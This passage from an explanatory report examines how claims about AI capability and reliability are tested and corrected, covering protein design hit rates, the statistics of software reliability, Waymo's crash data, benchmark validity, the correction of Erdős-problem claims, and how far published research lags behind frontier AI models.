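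Binder design suggests that AI is already improving the odds that a tested design will work. Anthropic's models achieved hit rates between 22% and 35%, against the 10–15% that the company gives as typical. For RBX1, a protein from an open design contest, 40% of one model's designs bound, compared with 3.7% of the contestants'. At the higher rate, a laboratory needs to test two or three designs for each binder it finds, instead of 27. But the average includes total failures. None of the 90 designs for a protein called MBP was confirmed to bind, and a laboratory that had tested only those would have learned only that MBP is a difficult target.

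Ranking candidates works best where earlier tests of the same kind have shown which ones succeed. Protein designers can learn from thousands of published binding results, but no such record exists for a new type of enzyme system. GNoME ranked its crystals by calculated stability, which poorly predicted whether chemists would find them new or useful.

### Can AI-run laboratories keep up?

Automated laboratories could let researchers check more claims, and they have improved since 2023. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it designed more than 36,000 reactions for making a protein outside living cells. A team of people could not pipette that many reactions by hand in the same time. The best recipes cut the cost of producing the protein by 40%.

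Measuring instruments also need less attention than they used to. SelectScience's *Carterra enables Anthropic's autonomous AI Protein Design Study via its HT-SPR Binding* describes a machine that measures many proteins against many targets in a few unattended runs, with as little as 1% of the usual sample. The article promotes the manufacturer, Carterra, so its general claims deserve caution, but it includes a useful comparison. Investigators put Claude's best RBX1 binder and the contest winner on the same array and found that Claude's design bound about twelve times more tightly. Testing both on one array avoids the doubts that arise when two laboratories report separate hit rates.

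AI can also shorten the wait between a measurement and its interpretation. Anthropic gave Claude the raw files from a contract laboratory's routine analysis of one chemical sample. Claude put the sample's purity at 96.4% within 25 minutes, close to the laboratory's figure of 96.33%. The laboratory's written report had arrived four days after the first measurement, mostly because samples wait in a queue. Claude at first claimed that four peaks had disappeared during a follow-up test, but found on rechecking that only two had. This was a single sample of a known compound, so it is weak evidence about novel materials, where the A-Lab's software went wrong.

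All this is strong evidence that AI can increase the number of tests, but weaker evidence that it speeds up verification, because laboratories can use the same robots to produce new claims, and so far they mostly have. GPT-5's 36,000 reactions were a search for better recipes, and someone outside the project would still have to confirm the best one. The A-Lab also produced claims much faster than its critics could examine them.

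The other reason is that more machines shorten the wait for a test but not the test itself. With enough equipment, a laboratory could test 10,000 binders in the weeks it now needs for 1,000. With enough patients, a hundred lung drugs could go through trials at the same time, but each trial would still have to follow its patients for about a year. The Transmitter expects experiments on animal behaviour to require manual work for many years, and the animals will take as long as ever to learn a task or grow old.

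## How can engineers trust a system that is replaced before it is proven?

A drug's molecule stays the same throughout a trial that can take years, but software often changes while people are still collecting evidence about it. If a company replaces an AI system every few months, it may withdraw each version before anyone has used it enough to show that it rarely fails. Engineers then have to decide how much of the old version's record applies to the new one.

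### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same small chance p of failing each time someone uses it, and one use doesn't affect another. The chance of getting through n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Even an unreliable system will occasionally manage this by luck. To allow for that, statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

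Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n uses of a system without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 3 in n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but n uses without a failure aren't enough to show that.

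Suppose people use an AI system 1,000 times a day, someone checks every result, and the maker replaces the system every 90 days. A version that never fails will have been used 90,000 times when it is replaced, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/90,000, or 1 in 30,000. If users need a failure rate below 1 in a million, they have to see 3 million uses without a failure. That takes 3,000 days, or more than eight years, and by then the maker is on its 34th version. A single failure along the way would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million uses.

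Evidence accumulates faster when a system is used more. About 33,000 checked uses a day would be enough to reach the target within 90 days. But somebody has to check each of those uses, because a failure that nobody notices gets recorded as a success.

### Why testing can't prove very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced a harder version of this problem decades ago. The usual requirement for critical systems in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this requirement is not excessive. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

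In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers running a single copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see it fail once. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but the equipment was so expensive that engineers could rarely test more than ten.

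Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after watching a program run perfectly. If the observer knew nothing about the program beforehand and has seen it run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about one chance in a thousand of lasting a million. To expect a billion hours without failure, an observer must either watch the program run for that long or have very good reasons for confidence before the test begins.

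Programmers normally fix the faults they find, so a program should improve during testing. But the improvement slows, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and the remaining ones rarely show up. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, 98% of inputs still caused a failure after programmers removed the first bug, and fewer than 0.1% did after they removed the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the airliner standard once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding just the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

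A fix can also introduce a new fault of any severity. Littlewood and Strigini thought the only way to rule this out was to run the repaired program for a long time. Even a small update therefore reduces the confidence engineers had built up.

These calculations are less discouraging when engineers can test a system faster than people use it. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program receives only one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, 16 days of testing would be enough. An AI system that makes 1,000 decisions a day could perhaps work through 3 million stored cases overnight. This helps only if somebody already knows the right answers and the stored cases resemble those the system will handle in use.

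The rules for airliner software set no numerical limit on its errors because no available method could confirm that the software met one. They called instead for good development practice and documentation, which Littlewood and Strigini thought gave far less assurance than was needed. Under British nuclear regulators' guidelines, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to get any further safety from separate equipment.

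The British approach suits systems that change often. Engineers could demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for the AI system in the example after 30 days without a failure, well within its lifetime. If an independent safeguard were equally reliable, the two would fail together only once in 100 million uses. But safeguards can share weaknesses, as Lean's kernels did. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, separate teams wrote programs for the same task, and the programs failed together more often than they would have by chance, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

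### When an old version's record counts

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a December 2025 email in which Strigini repeated the point about driverless cars. The standard inference from accident-free driving holds only if neither the car nor the way people use it changes. An update breaks that assumption, but engineers would be foolish to ignore everything they learned from the previous version.

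Partial credit could mean that past uses count for less after each replacement. If half the credit carries over each time, the example system can never build up the equivalent of more than 180,000 clean uses, however many flawless versions its maker releases. That gives a bound of 1 in 60,000, only twice as good as starting from nothing each time. For the maker to reach 1 in a million eventually, 97% of the credit would have to carry over at every replacement.

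Nobody knows the right percentage for software. Engineers who strengthen one part of a machine can often work out which other parts the change affects, and the old record still applies to the rest. Littlewood and Strigini recommend the same gradual approach for software, with small changes and simple connections between parts, but they found no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. This is harder with neural networks, because retraining can adjust numbers throughout the model and change its behaviour on tasks nobody meant to affect.

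Engineers can also look at the developer's track record. If a company has released n versions and all of them met the target, an observer with no other information should estimate the next one's chance of meeting it as (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure. That risk may be acceptable for a photo editor but not for a reactor. And if each version was replaced after only 90 days, the company probably couldn't have confirmed that all ten met the target.

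### Approving updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to decide how much new evidence to require when a company updates a medical device that uses AI, such as a program that reads scans. One answer is a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and their risks and benefits. The FDA authorises these changes as part of the original marketing application (Ropes & Gray, 2024). The current rules are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to the law firm Ballard Spahr, manufacturers don't have to submit a new application for each change the plan covers.

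For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain its program on images from a new type of scanner, then test it on 3,000 scans for which doctors have already confirmed the diagnosis. If the program makes no mistakes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on its error rate, and the test might take an afternoon. The manufacturer can repeat this for every version, so it doesn't have to rely on the old version's record.

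The plan moves much of the regulator's checking from the product to the procedure. This saves time, but the manufacturer runs the tests itself, so they are less independent than a regulator's review of each update. If the manufacturer tests every update on the same 3,000 scans, it may gradually tailor the program to them. The plan also covers only changes that somebody foresaw.

### What driverless cars have shown

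Driverless cars are the best test case, because people have counted their crashes over a very large distance. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far such cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. American road crashes kill 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

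Even this is optimistic, because a real fleet will probably be involved in some deaths. If driverless cars were 20% safer than human drivers, it would take about 11 billion miles of driving to have a good chance of proving it. Google's fleet had driven only 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to RAND's figure of 275 million, but it doesn't settle the question, because RAND's figure assumes a single unchanging system and no deaths. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of deaths, and it doesn't report deaths separately.

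The evidence on more common harms is strong. Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 or so that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo makes this comparison itself, but it has to report its crashes to federal regulators, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation.

Waymo's figures combine all its software and hardware versions. The company argues that separating the versions would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that safety researchers also pool different manufacturers' cars when they study automatic braking. It also says that recent driving dominates the total, which is partly true. Quartz (2026) reported over 220 million miles up to March, so the next three months contributed nearly a fifth of the June total.

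But the cars have changed. In February, Waymo (2026) announced that it was starting to run its sixth-generation system without human drivers. The new system has 42% fewer sensors than the previous one, with 13 cameras instead of 29, according to Quartz (2026), and selected members of the public began riding in it only in May. So most of the miles up to June probably came from older hardware. Waymo (2024) had predicted that experience from earlier generations would "drastically" reduce the driving needed to validate the new one. That is plausible, since the cars share what the fleet has learned, but the published figures include no separate crash rate for the sixth generation.

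If Waymo replaced its software every 90 days, it could show that each version caused fewer serious injuries than human drivers, but not that it caused fewer deaths. Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. Human drivers in its cities have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without such a crash would show that a version did better. The whole fleet could drive that far in less than four weeks. Showing the same for deaths, using the national rate, would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 16 months of driving.

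A good average can also hide particular faults. Waymo's robotaxis had been driving past stopped school buses, and the company finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025. Almost a year later, the federal road safety agency opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The case shows how long it can take to find out whether an update has solved a problem. The later incidents don't prove that the fix made no difference, since the fleet was growing and had more time to cause them.

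Waymo's safety comparison also leaves out freeways, where it has not yet driven enough, and its cars have had problems there. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a recall in June 2026. In November, California barred the company's cars from its freeways. State officials said that three of them had entered closed construction zones and that another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic, as The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports. By the end of the month Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The company knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem. The incidents don't contradict its record on city streets, but they show that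 reliability in one setting may not carry over to another.

### More code than people can review

Most software doesn't need to be as reliable as an airliner, but somebody still has to review it, and AI has greatly increased how much there is to review. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to Anthropic's securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If reading one engineer's daily code took ten minutes in 2024, it would now take more than seven and a half hours.

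Reviewers were already falling behind in 2025. Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams, found that teams that used AI heavily completed 98% more code changes, but each change took 91% longer to get through review. Bugs per developer rose by 9%. These are correlations, and busy teams may have adopted AI first. Faros also has a commercial interest in the findings. Still, they fit the earlier example of a queue with a fixed number of checkers.

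Volunteers who maintain free software have the same problem with bug reports. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. At the end of January 2026, he stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws after a flood of worthless reports written by AI. Fewer than one in twenty reports in 2025 described a real vulnerability, but the maintainers had to investigate all of them to find out which ones did.

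Even with better reports, the bottleneck remains because people still have to fix the flaws. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of security flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% had a recorded fix. Some fixes may be missing from the ledger, and many of the reports may have been recent. Each fix also creates a new version, which somebody has to test before users can safely install it.

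### Releasing software in stages

Software engineers have long coped with frequent changes by making them easier to test and undo. They write automated tests, which a computer can run on every new version within minutes. The old version's results are little evidence about the new version, but rerunning the tests takes almost no effort. Replacing a version therefore hardly slows verification of whatever the tests cover.

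Engineers also release new versions gradually. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to a new version. If the new version fails once in every 1,000 requests, about ten requests will fail on the first day. The engineers can then send all requests to the old version again, whereas an immediate full release would have caused about 1,000 failures that day. They don't need to prove in advance that the new version is reliable, provided that failures are easy to notice and reverse.

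This works much less well for rare faults. If the first 10,000 requests all succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 failures a day after a full release. A fault that affects one request in a million would take about 100 days to appear in the trial group, so a company that releases a new version every 90 days might well miss it. Engineers also can't reverse every failure, since restoring last week's software won't recover stolen passwords or undo an injury.

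## How are claims about what AI can do confirmed or overturned?

Regulators and researchers can follow a robotaxi fleet for years and count its crashes. Most claims about what AI can do start with much less evidence, often a benchmark score that a company publishes on the day it releases a model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it announced a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems.

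Other people can then rerun the test, try the model on new problems, run a controlled trial with users, or see what happens when people use the model at work. Few claims go through all these stages. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show | Time after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's announcement | The model did something at least once | How often it fails, or how much help it had | Same day |
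| Outside rerun of the same test | The developer reported the score accurately | Whether the test measures the skill it is named after | Days or weeks |
| Test on fresh problems | The model isn't repeating answers it has seen | Whether the skill is useful to people | Weeks or months |
| Controlled trial with users | People do a set task better with the model | Whether they would do better in their own jobs | Months to a year |
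| Ordinary work | How results change once people use the model | How much of the change is due to AI | A year or more |

### A claim that lasted a day

Thomas Bloom, of the University of Manchester, runs a website that catalogues the thousands of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and marks each one as open or solved. On 12 October 2025 OpenAI's Sebastien Bubeck accurately reported that GPT-5 had found a twenty-year-old solution to a problem on the list. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how the claim then grew. A colleague wrote that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten problems "listed as open", and Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

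Mathematicians objected within hours, and Bubeck tried to backtrack the next day, according to Marcus, a critic of the AI industry. The Decoder reported Bloom's explanation that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed, and Weil deleted his post.

This correction was quick because the person who knew the list best was already watching, the question was clear (had anyone published a solution before?), and anyone could look up the older papers without using GPT-5. Similarly, on Christmas Day, Kevin Barreto, now a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that AI had solved another of the problems. A few hours later, a user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

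The next claims held up. By 4 January 2026 Barreto and his friend Liam Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, and nobody could find an earlier solution. On 20 May OpenAI announced a far more important result, a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Outside experts had examined this claim before the public heard it, since OpenAI simultaneously published a paper in which nine mathematicians commented on the proof and its correctness. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that Bloom was among the supporters.

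Such experts may not always be available. Tao, once among the most active commenters on Bloom's site, has stepped away to do his own work. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read.

### What announcements leave out

A correct result can still give a misleading picture of a model's ability. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, summarise a lecture in which Tao complained that companies announce their successes but not their failures. They also often leave out what the attempts cost, how much human mathematicians helped, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. When OpenAI published ten new results in August 2026, it put the cost of each at under $2,000. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI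 hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

OpenAI disclosed more when it released its 722 papers in October. Of the problems it had tried, the papers covered 372, or about 9%, and it claimed to have fully solved about 6%. Leech and colleagues note that the company had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. The two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty, which is another reason a success rate means little unless people can see the problems. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs.

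Even a stated success rate can be hard to interpret. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team reported that its AI agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine were formal statements covering seven problems, because some problems have several parts or variants. The agent had unambiguously resolved four of the seven, and two others remained open. The proof checker Lean had verified all nine proofs, so the disagreement was only about what counts as solving a problem.

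### Rerunning the developer's test

The research group Epoch AI checked whether companies exaggerate their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers, all released between 2023 and 2025, and compared the published scores with its own. Chance could easily explain all eight gaps. The largest was for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which had a published score of 69.8% but scored 67% in Epoch's test. Mistral Large's published score, which came from another evaluator, was 2.7 points lower than Epoch's.

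This is good evidence against large exaggerations on this test, but it can't rule out small ones. Epoch's scores have a standard error of two to three points, so a company could add four points to one model's score without it being noticeable. But the published scores averaged less than one point above Epoch's, which suggests that companies don't generally inflate them by much. Epoch warns that the result may not apply to other benchmarks, or to other models from the same companies.

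Outsiders can rerun a test only if they can use the model, and a rerun repeats any fault in the test. Suppose a model can really solve 60% of problems of a certain kind, but has already seen the answers to a fifth of the test questions. It will score 68%, and a rerun will also give 68%.

### Why a high score is weak evidence of general ability

Once benchmark questions are public, they tend to end up in the text that companies use to train new models. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4 answered 65% of the published physics questions correctly, but only 26% of newly generated ones. Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without seeing its answers, much as coaching raises someone's score on an IQ test without making them better at other tasks.

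A test may also be a poor measure of the skill it is supposed to measure, a problem researchers call low construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of language-model benchmarks. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, and found 2,189 that matched. An AI model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts selected 445 and answered a set of questions about each.

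Nearly every paper had a weakness. About 78% defined the ability they were testing, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest couldn't easily tell whether a two-point lead was due to chance. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

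The review has limits. Most papers had a single main reviewer, and when two people independently reviewed a sample of 46, they agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies had published without peer review. A benchmark with a missing justification may still be a good test. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, to be generally valid for school mathematics. They object to treating a high score as proof of general logical reasoning, and they think leaked questions have probably raised the scores.

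Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether the benchmarks measure the skills they are named for. If reasoning and knowledge are separate skills, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they didn't. One test of social bias, often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other bias tests. This may be because some broad ability affects most of the scores. If so, a high score would be evidence of a model's general strength, but very weak evidence of the particular skill in the benchmark's name.

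Faulty tests can also make AI look worse than it is. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If a third of a test's answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly scores about 67%. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) described an update that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that AI models showed significantly higher mathematical ability on the corrected version.

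This correction came 19 months after Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024. Epoch keeps the problems unpublished to prevent leaks, so few outsiders can check them for mistakes. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to data from it, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that many of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known OpenAI was involved.

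### Problems that nobody has seen

Testers can avoid leaked questions by using new ones. In the First Proof project, mathematicians contribute problems they have solved in their own research but never published. In the second round, four AI systems attempted ten problems, and about thirty referees reviewed the 39 answers without knowing which system had written them. The best system got six or seven problems essentially right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The referees met for two days of intensive review, whereas a typical proof takes half a year or more to review. But the referees had to be paid, and they would have to repeat the work for each new model.

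Epoch AI and Bloom avoided the need for referees by using unsolved problems and requiring formal proofs. Bloom chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean. Epoch's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and four other models solved none.

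Astra's 98% and 3% are consistent because the first is for problems whose answers are known and the second is for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, often for decades. Astra also had to write its proofs in Lean, which can be much harder than finding them. OpenAI's proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, because it relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't yet contain.

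With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the problems, at a total cost of over $220,000. It solved one of these in all six attempts but two others in only one of three attempts. A single success shows that a model can solve a problem, but not that it will do so reliably.

### Trials with users

A model that does well on its own may not help people much, because they may ask the wrong questions or fail to notice its mistakes. Researchers test this by giving some people the model and comparing them with others who don't have it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which people without a scientific background wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, compared with those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8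 to 7.9).

Odds 4.7 times as high raise the success rate by a smaller factor. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, their odds would have been 1 to 4, and odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 54% of the AI group succeeded. The study shows a clear benefit on this task, but the participants only had to write the instructions. Carrying them out in a laboratory also takes practical skill, as the builders of the TEA laser discovered. Such a trial takes months to organise and analyse, and researchers may have to repeat it when a better model appears.

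### A study that spread for six months

Evidence of how AI changes ordinary work matters most to employers and is the hardest for outsiders to check. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper about an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, the paper reported that teams using the tool produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations. The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic covered the paper, as Futurism recounts, and the prominent MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it.

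A computer scientist from outside MIT then raised doubts, according to Digital Watch's *Integrity concerns prompt MIT to reject AI innovation study*. MIT conducted a confidential review in early February 2025. On 16 May it announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn because the author had not requested this himself. Acemoglu and Autor said they spoke publicly because the unpublished paper was already affecting discussions of AI and science.

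The public correction took six months, compared with about a day for the claim about Erdős problems. Anyone could look up the old mathematics papers, but a reader of Toner-Rodgers's paper couldn't inspect the company's records or repeat the study. A 44% increase is also surprising but not impossible, so the paper wouldn't obviously fail any simple test. MIT's review was confidential, so the public heard nothing about it for three months.

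MIT never said what was wrong with the data, citing student privacy. Its statement also doesn't show that AI fails to help materials researchers, so people who had relied on the paper were left without evidence either way.

### Denials that went out of date

Claims that AI can't do something also need checking, and failed attempts are weak evidence for them. A model may fail because it lacks the ability or because of poor elicitation, the term researchers use for the prompts, tools, settings and computing effort that testers use to get a performance from a model. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem when told that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to make the problem sound easier. In late 2024, the UK AI Security Institute found that the best outside tools raised the average success rate on a programming benchmark by almost 40% compared with a basic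 set-up. The institute acknowledges that its tests may underestimate what models can do.

An accurate statement that AI has not done something can quickly become misleading. After the embarrassment of October 2025, Tao thought AI was most useful for saving time on tasks such as literature searches, and it was reasonable to say that AI had found old solutions to Erdős problems but no new ones. That statement was out of date within three months, when Barreto and Price used AI to solve Problem 728. The unit distance result followed in May.

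Epoch's assessment became outdated even faster. On 1 September 2026, Epoch described AI breakthroughs on important open problems as "real but still fairly uncommon". By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, including the five that Astra had solved in Epoch's tests. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release, which used a model that outsiders couldn't test. Epoch had been right about the models it could use, but within weeks its description was no longer true of AI in general.

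People have a strong incentive to correct an exaggerated claim, especially a rival's. A denial that was right when written but is now outdated attracts less attention, because its author has nothing to retract. Fodor's paper, from February 2025, is still a useful guide to the faults of benchmarks. But Fodor concluded that language models lacked robust competence in many reasoning tasks, and doubted that FrontierMath could distinguish real mathematical skill from clever guessing, since it requires only numerical answers. Guessing can't explain a proof that Lean has checked line by line, so anyone reading the paper today needs newer evidence about the models.

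## Why does published research describe older AI models?

Researchers need months to test an AI model and write up the results, and journals take months more to review them. Meanwhile, AI companies keep releasing new models. Suppose a hospital team decides in January 2025 to study how well AI diagnoses rare diseases, and picks OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table follows this imaginary study until a health authority cites it. The model releases and scores in the table are real, and the scores come from an index that Epoch AI uses to rate models on a single scale. The latest version of GPT-4o in January 2025 scored 129.

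| Date | The study | Best model available | Its score | Points by which GPT-4o trails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The team chooses GPT-4o | o1 | 143 | 13 |
| June 2025 | The team runs its tests | o3-pro | 148 | 18 |
| September 2025 | The team submits a paper | GPT-5 | 150 | 21 |
| March 2026 | A journal publishes it | GPT-5.4 Pro | 159 | 29 |
| August 2026 | A health authority cites it | Claude Fable 5 | 162 | 33 |

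When the study was published, GPT-4o was 29 points behind. Of those points, 13 came from the team's choice of GPT-4o when o1 was already available. About 7 more built up while the team tested and wrote, and about 9 during review. Even with instant review, GPT-4o would have been more than 20 points behind at publication.

Real studies have the same problem. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* describes an Oxford study that found AI often gave people wrong health advice, mostly because of how those people asked their questions. The participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. When Axios reported this, ChatGPT was running on GPT-5.2, and Meta's Llama 4 had been out since April 2025.

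### What a point on the index means

Epoch AI builds its index from 41 benchmarks. Models have often taken different ones, so a simple average would penalise those that took the harder tests. Epoch AI therefore uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, on one scale. In simplified form,

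expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a is 0.1, a model ten points better scores 73%, and if a is 0.3, it scores 95%. A ten-point gap can therefore make a moderate difference on one task and an enormous one on another.

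Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since then. The best models without this ability had improved by about 6 points a year.

The index measures general ability. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows that a model's score changes when it is calculated from only one field's benchmarks, and Epoch warns that a specialised model can score low and still be very good in its own field. So the index is a reasonable guide to how far one general-purpose model is behind another, but a weak one to how much better the newer model would be at reading a heart trace.

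### An audit of 18,574 papers

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used the index to measure how far behind the research literature is. They searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. They then used a DeepSeek model to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming.

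They compared the best model each paper had tested with the frontier model, the highest-scoring model publicly available at the time of the test. They could make this comparison for 12,668 papers, and the median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the median gap is roughly 30% larger than the difference between those two models. About one paper in six had tested the frontier model itself.

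The gap grew by 4.07 points a year. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the models researchers used improved only about two thirds as fast. The median gap was 2.21 points for papers published in 2024 and 14.01 for later ones. For more than a year after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the best models were only a few points ahead of it, so researchers could keep using it without falling far behind. After reasoning models came out, researchers who kept using older models fell much further behind.

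Gringras and Salahshoor divide the lag into three parts. One is age, for example when a paper tests a model that its maker or a rival has since improved on.

Another reason is that some teams test a cheaper sibling of a stronger model. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150, along with GPT-5 mini at 146 and GPT-5 nano at 141. A team that tested nano that week would have used a brand-new model that scored nine points below GPT-5. In 4,014 papers, the tested model had a better sibling that was already available and had come out within 90 days of it, and the median difference was 12.63 points. That median is sensitive to a single release date. In 2,588 of the papers, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which the audit dates exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4's release one day earlier, which would exclude the pair and lower the median to 8.54.

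The third part consists of settings that papers don't report, such as whether the model could use tools or reason before answering. Among papers on reasoning models, 21.2% of the full texts and 2.2% of the abstracts stated whether reasoning was on. Only 36 of 3,052 full texts reported every setting that applied. Nobody can convert a missing setting into index points, so the 10.45 excludes this part. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that nine downgrades in model and settings could together cut a score on a programming benchmark from 80.8% to 9.9%. But they had direct measurements for only three of the nine, and each of those also involved switching to an older model.

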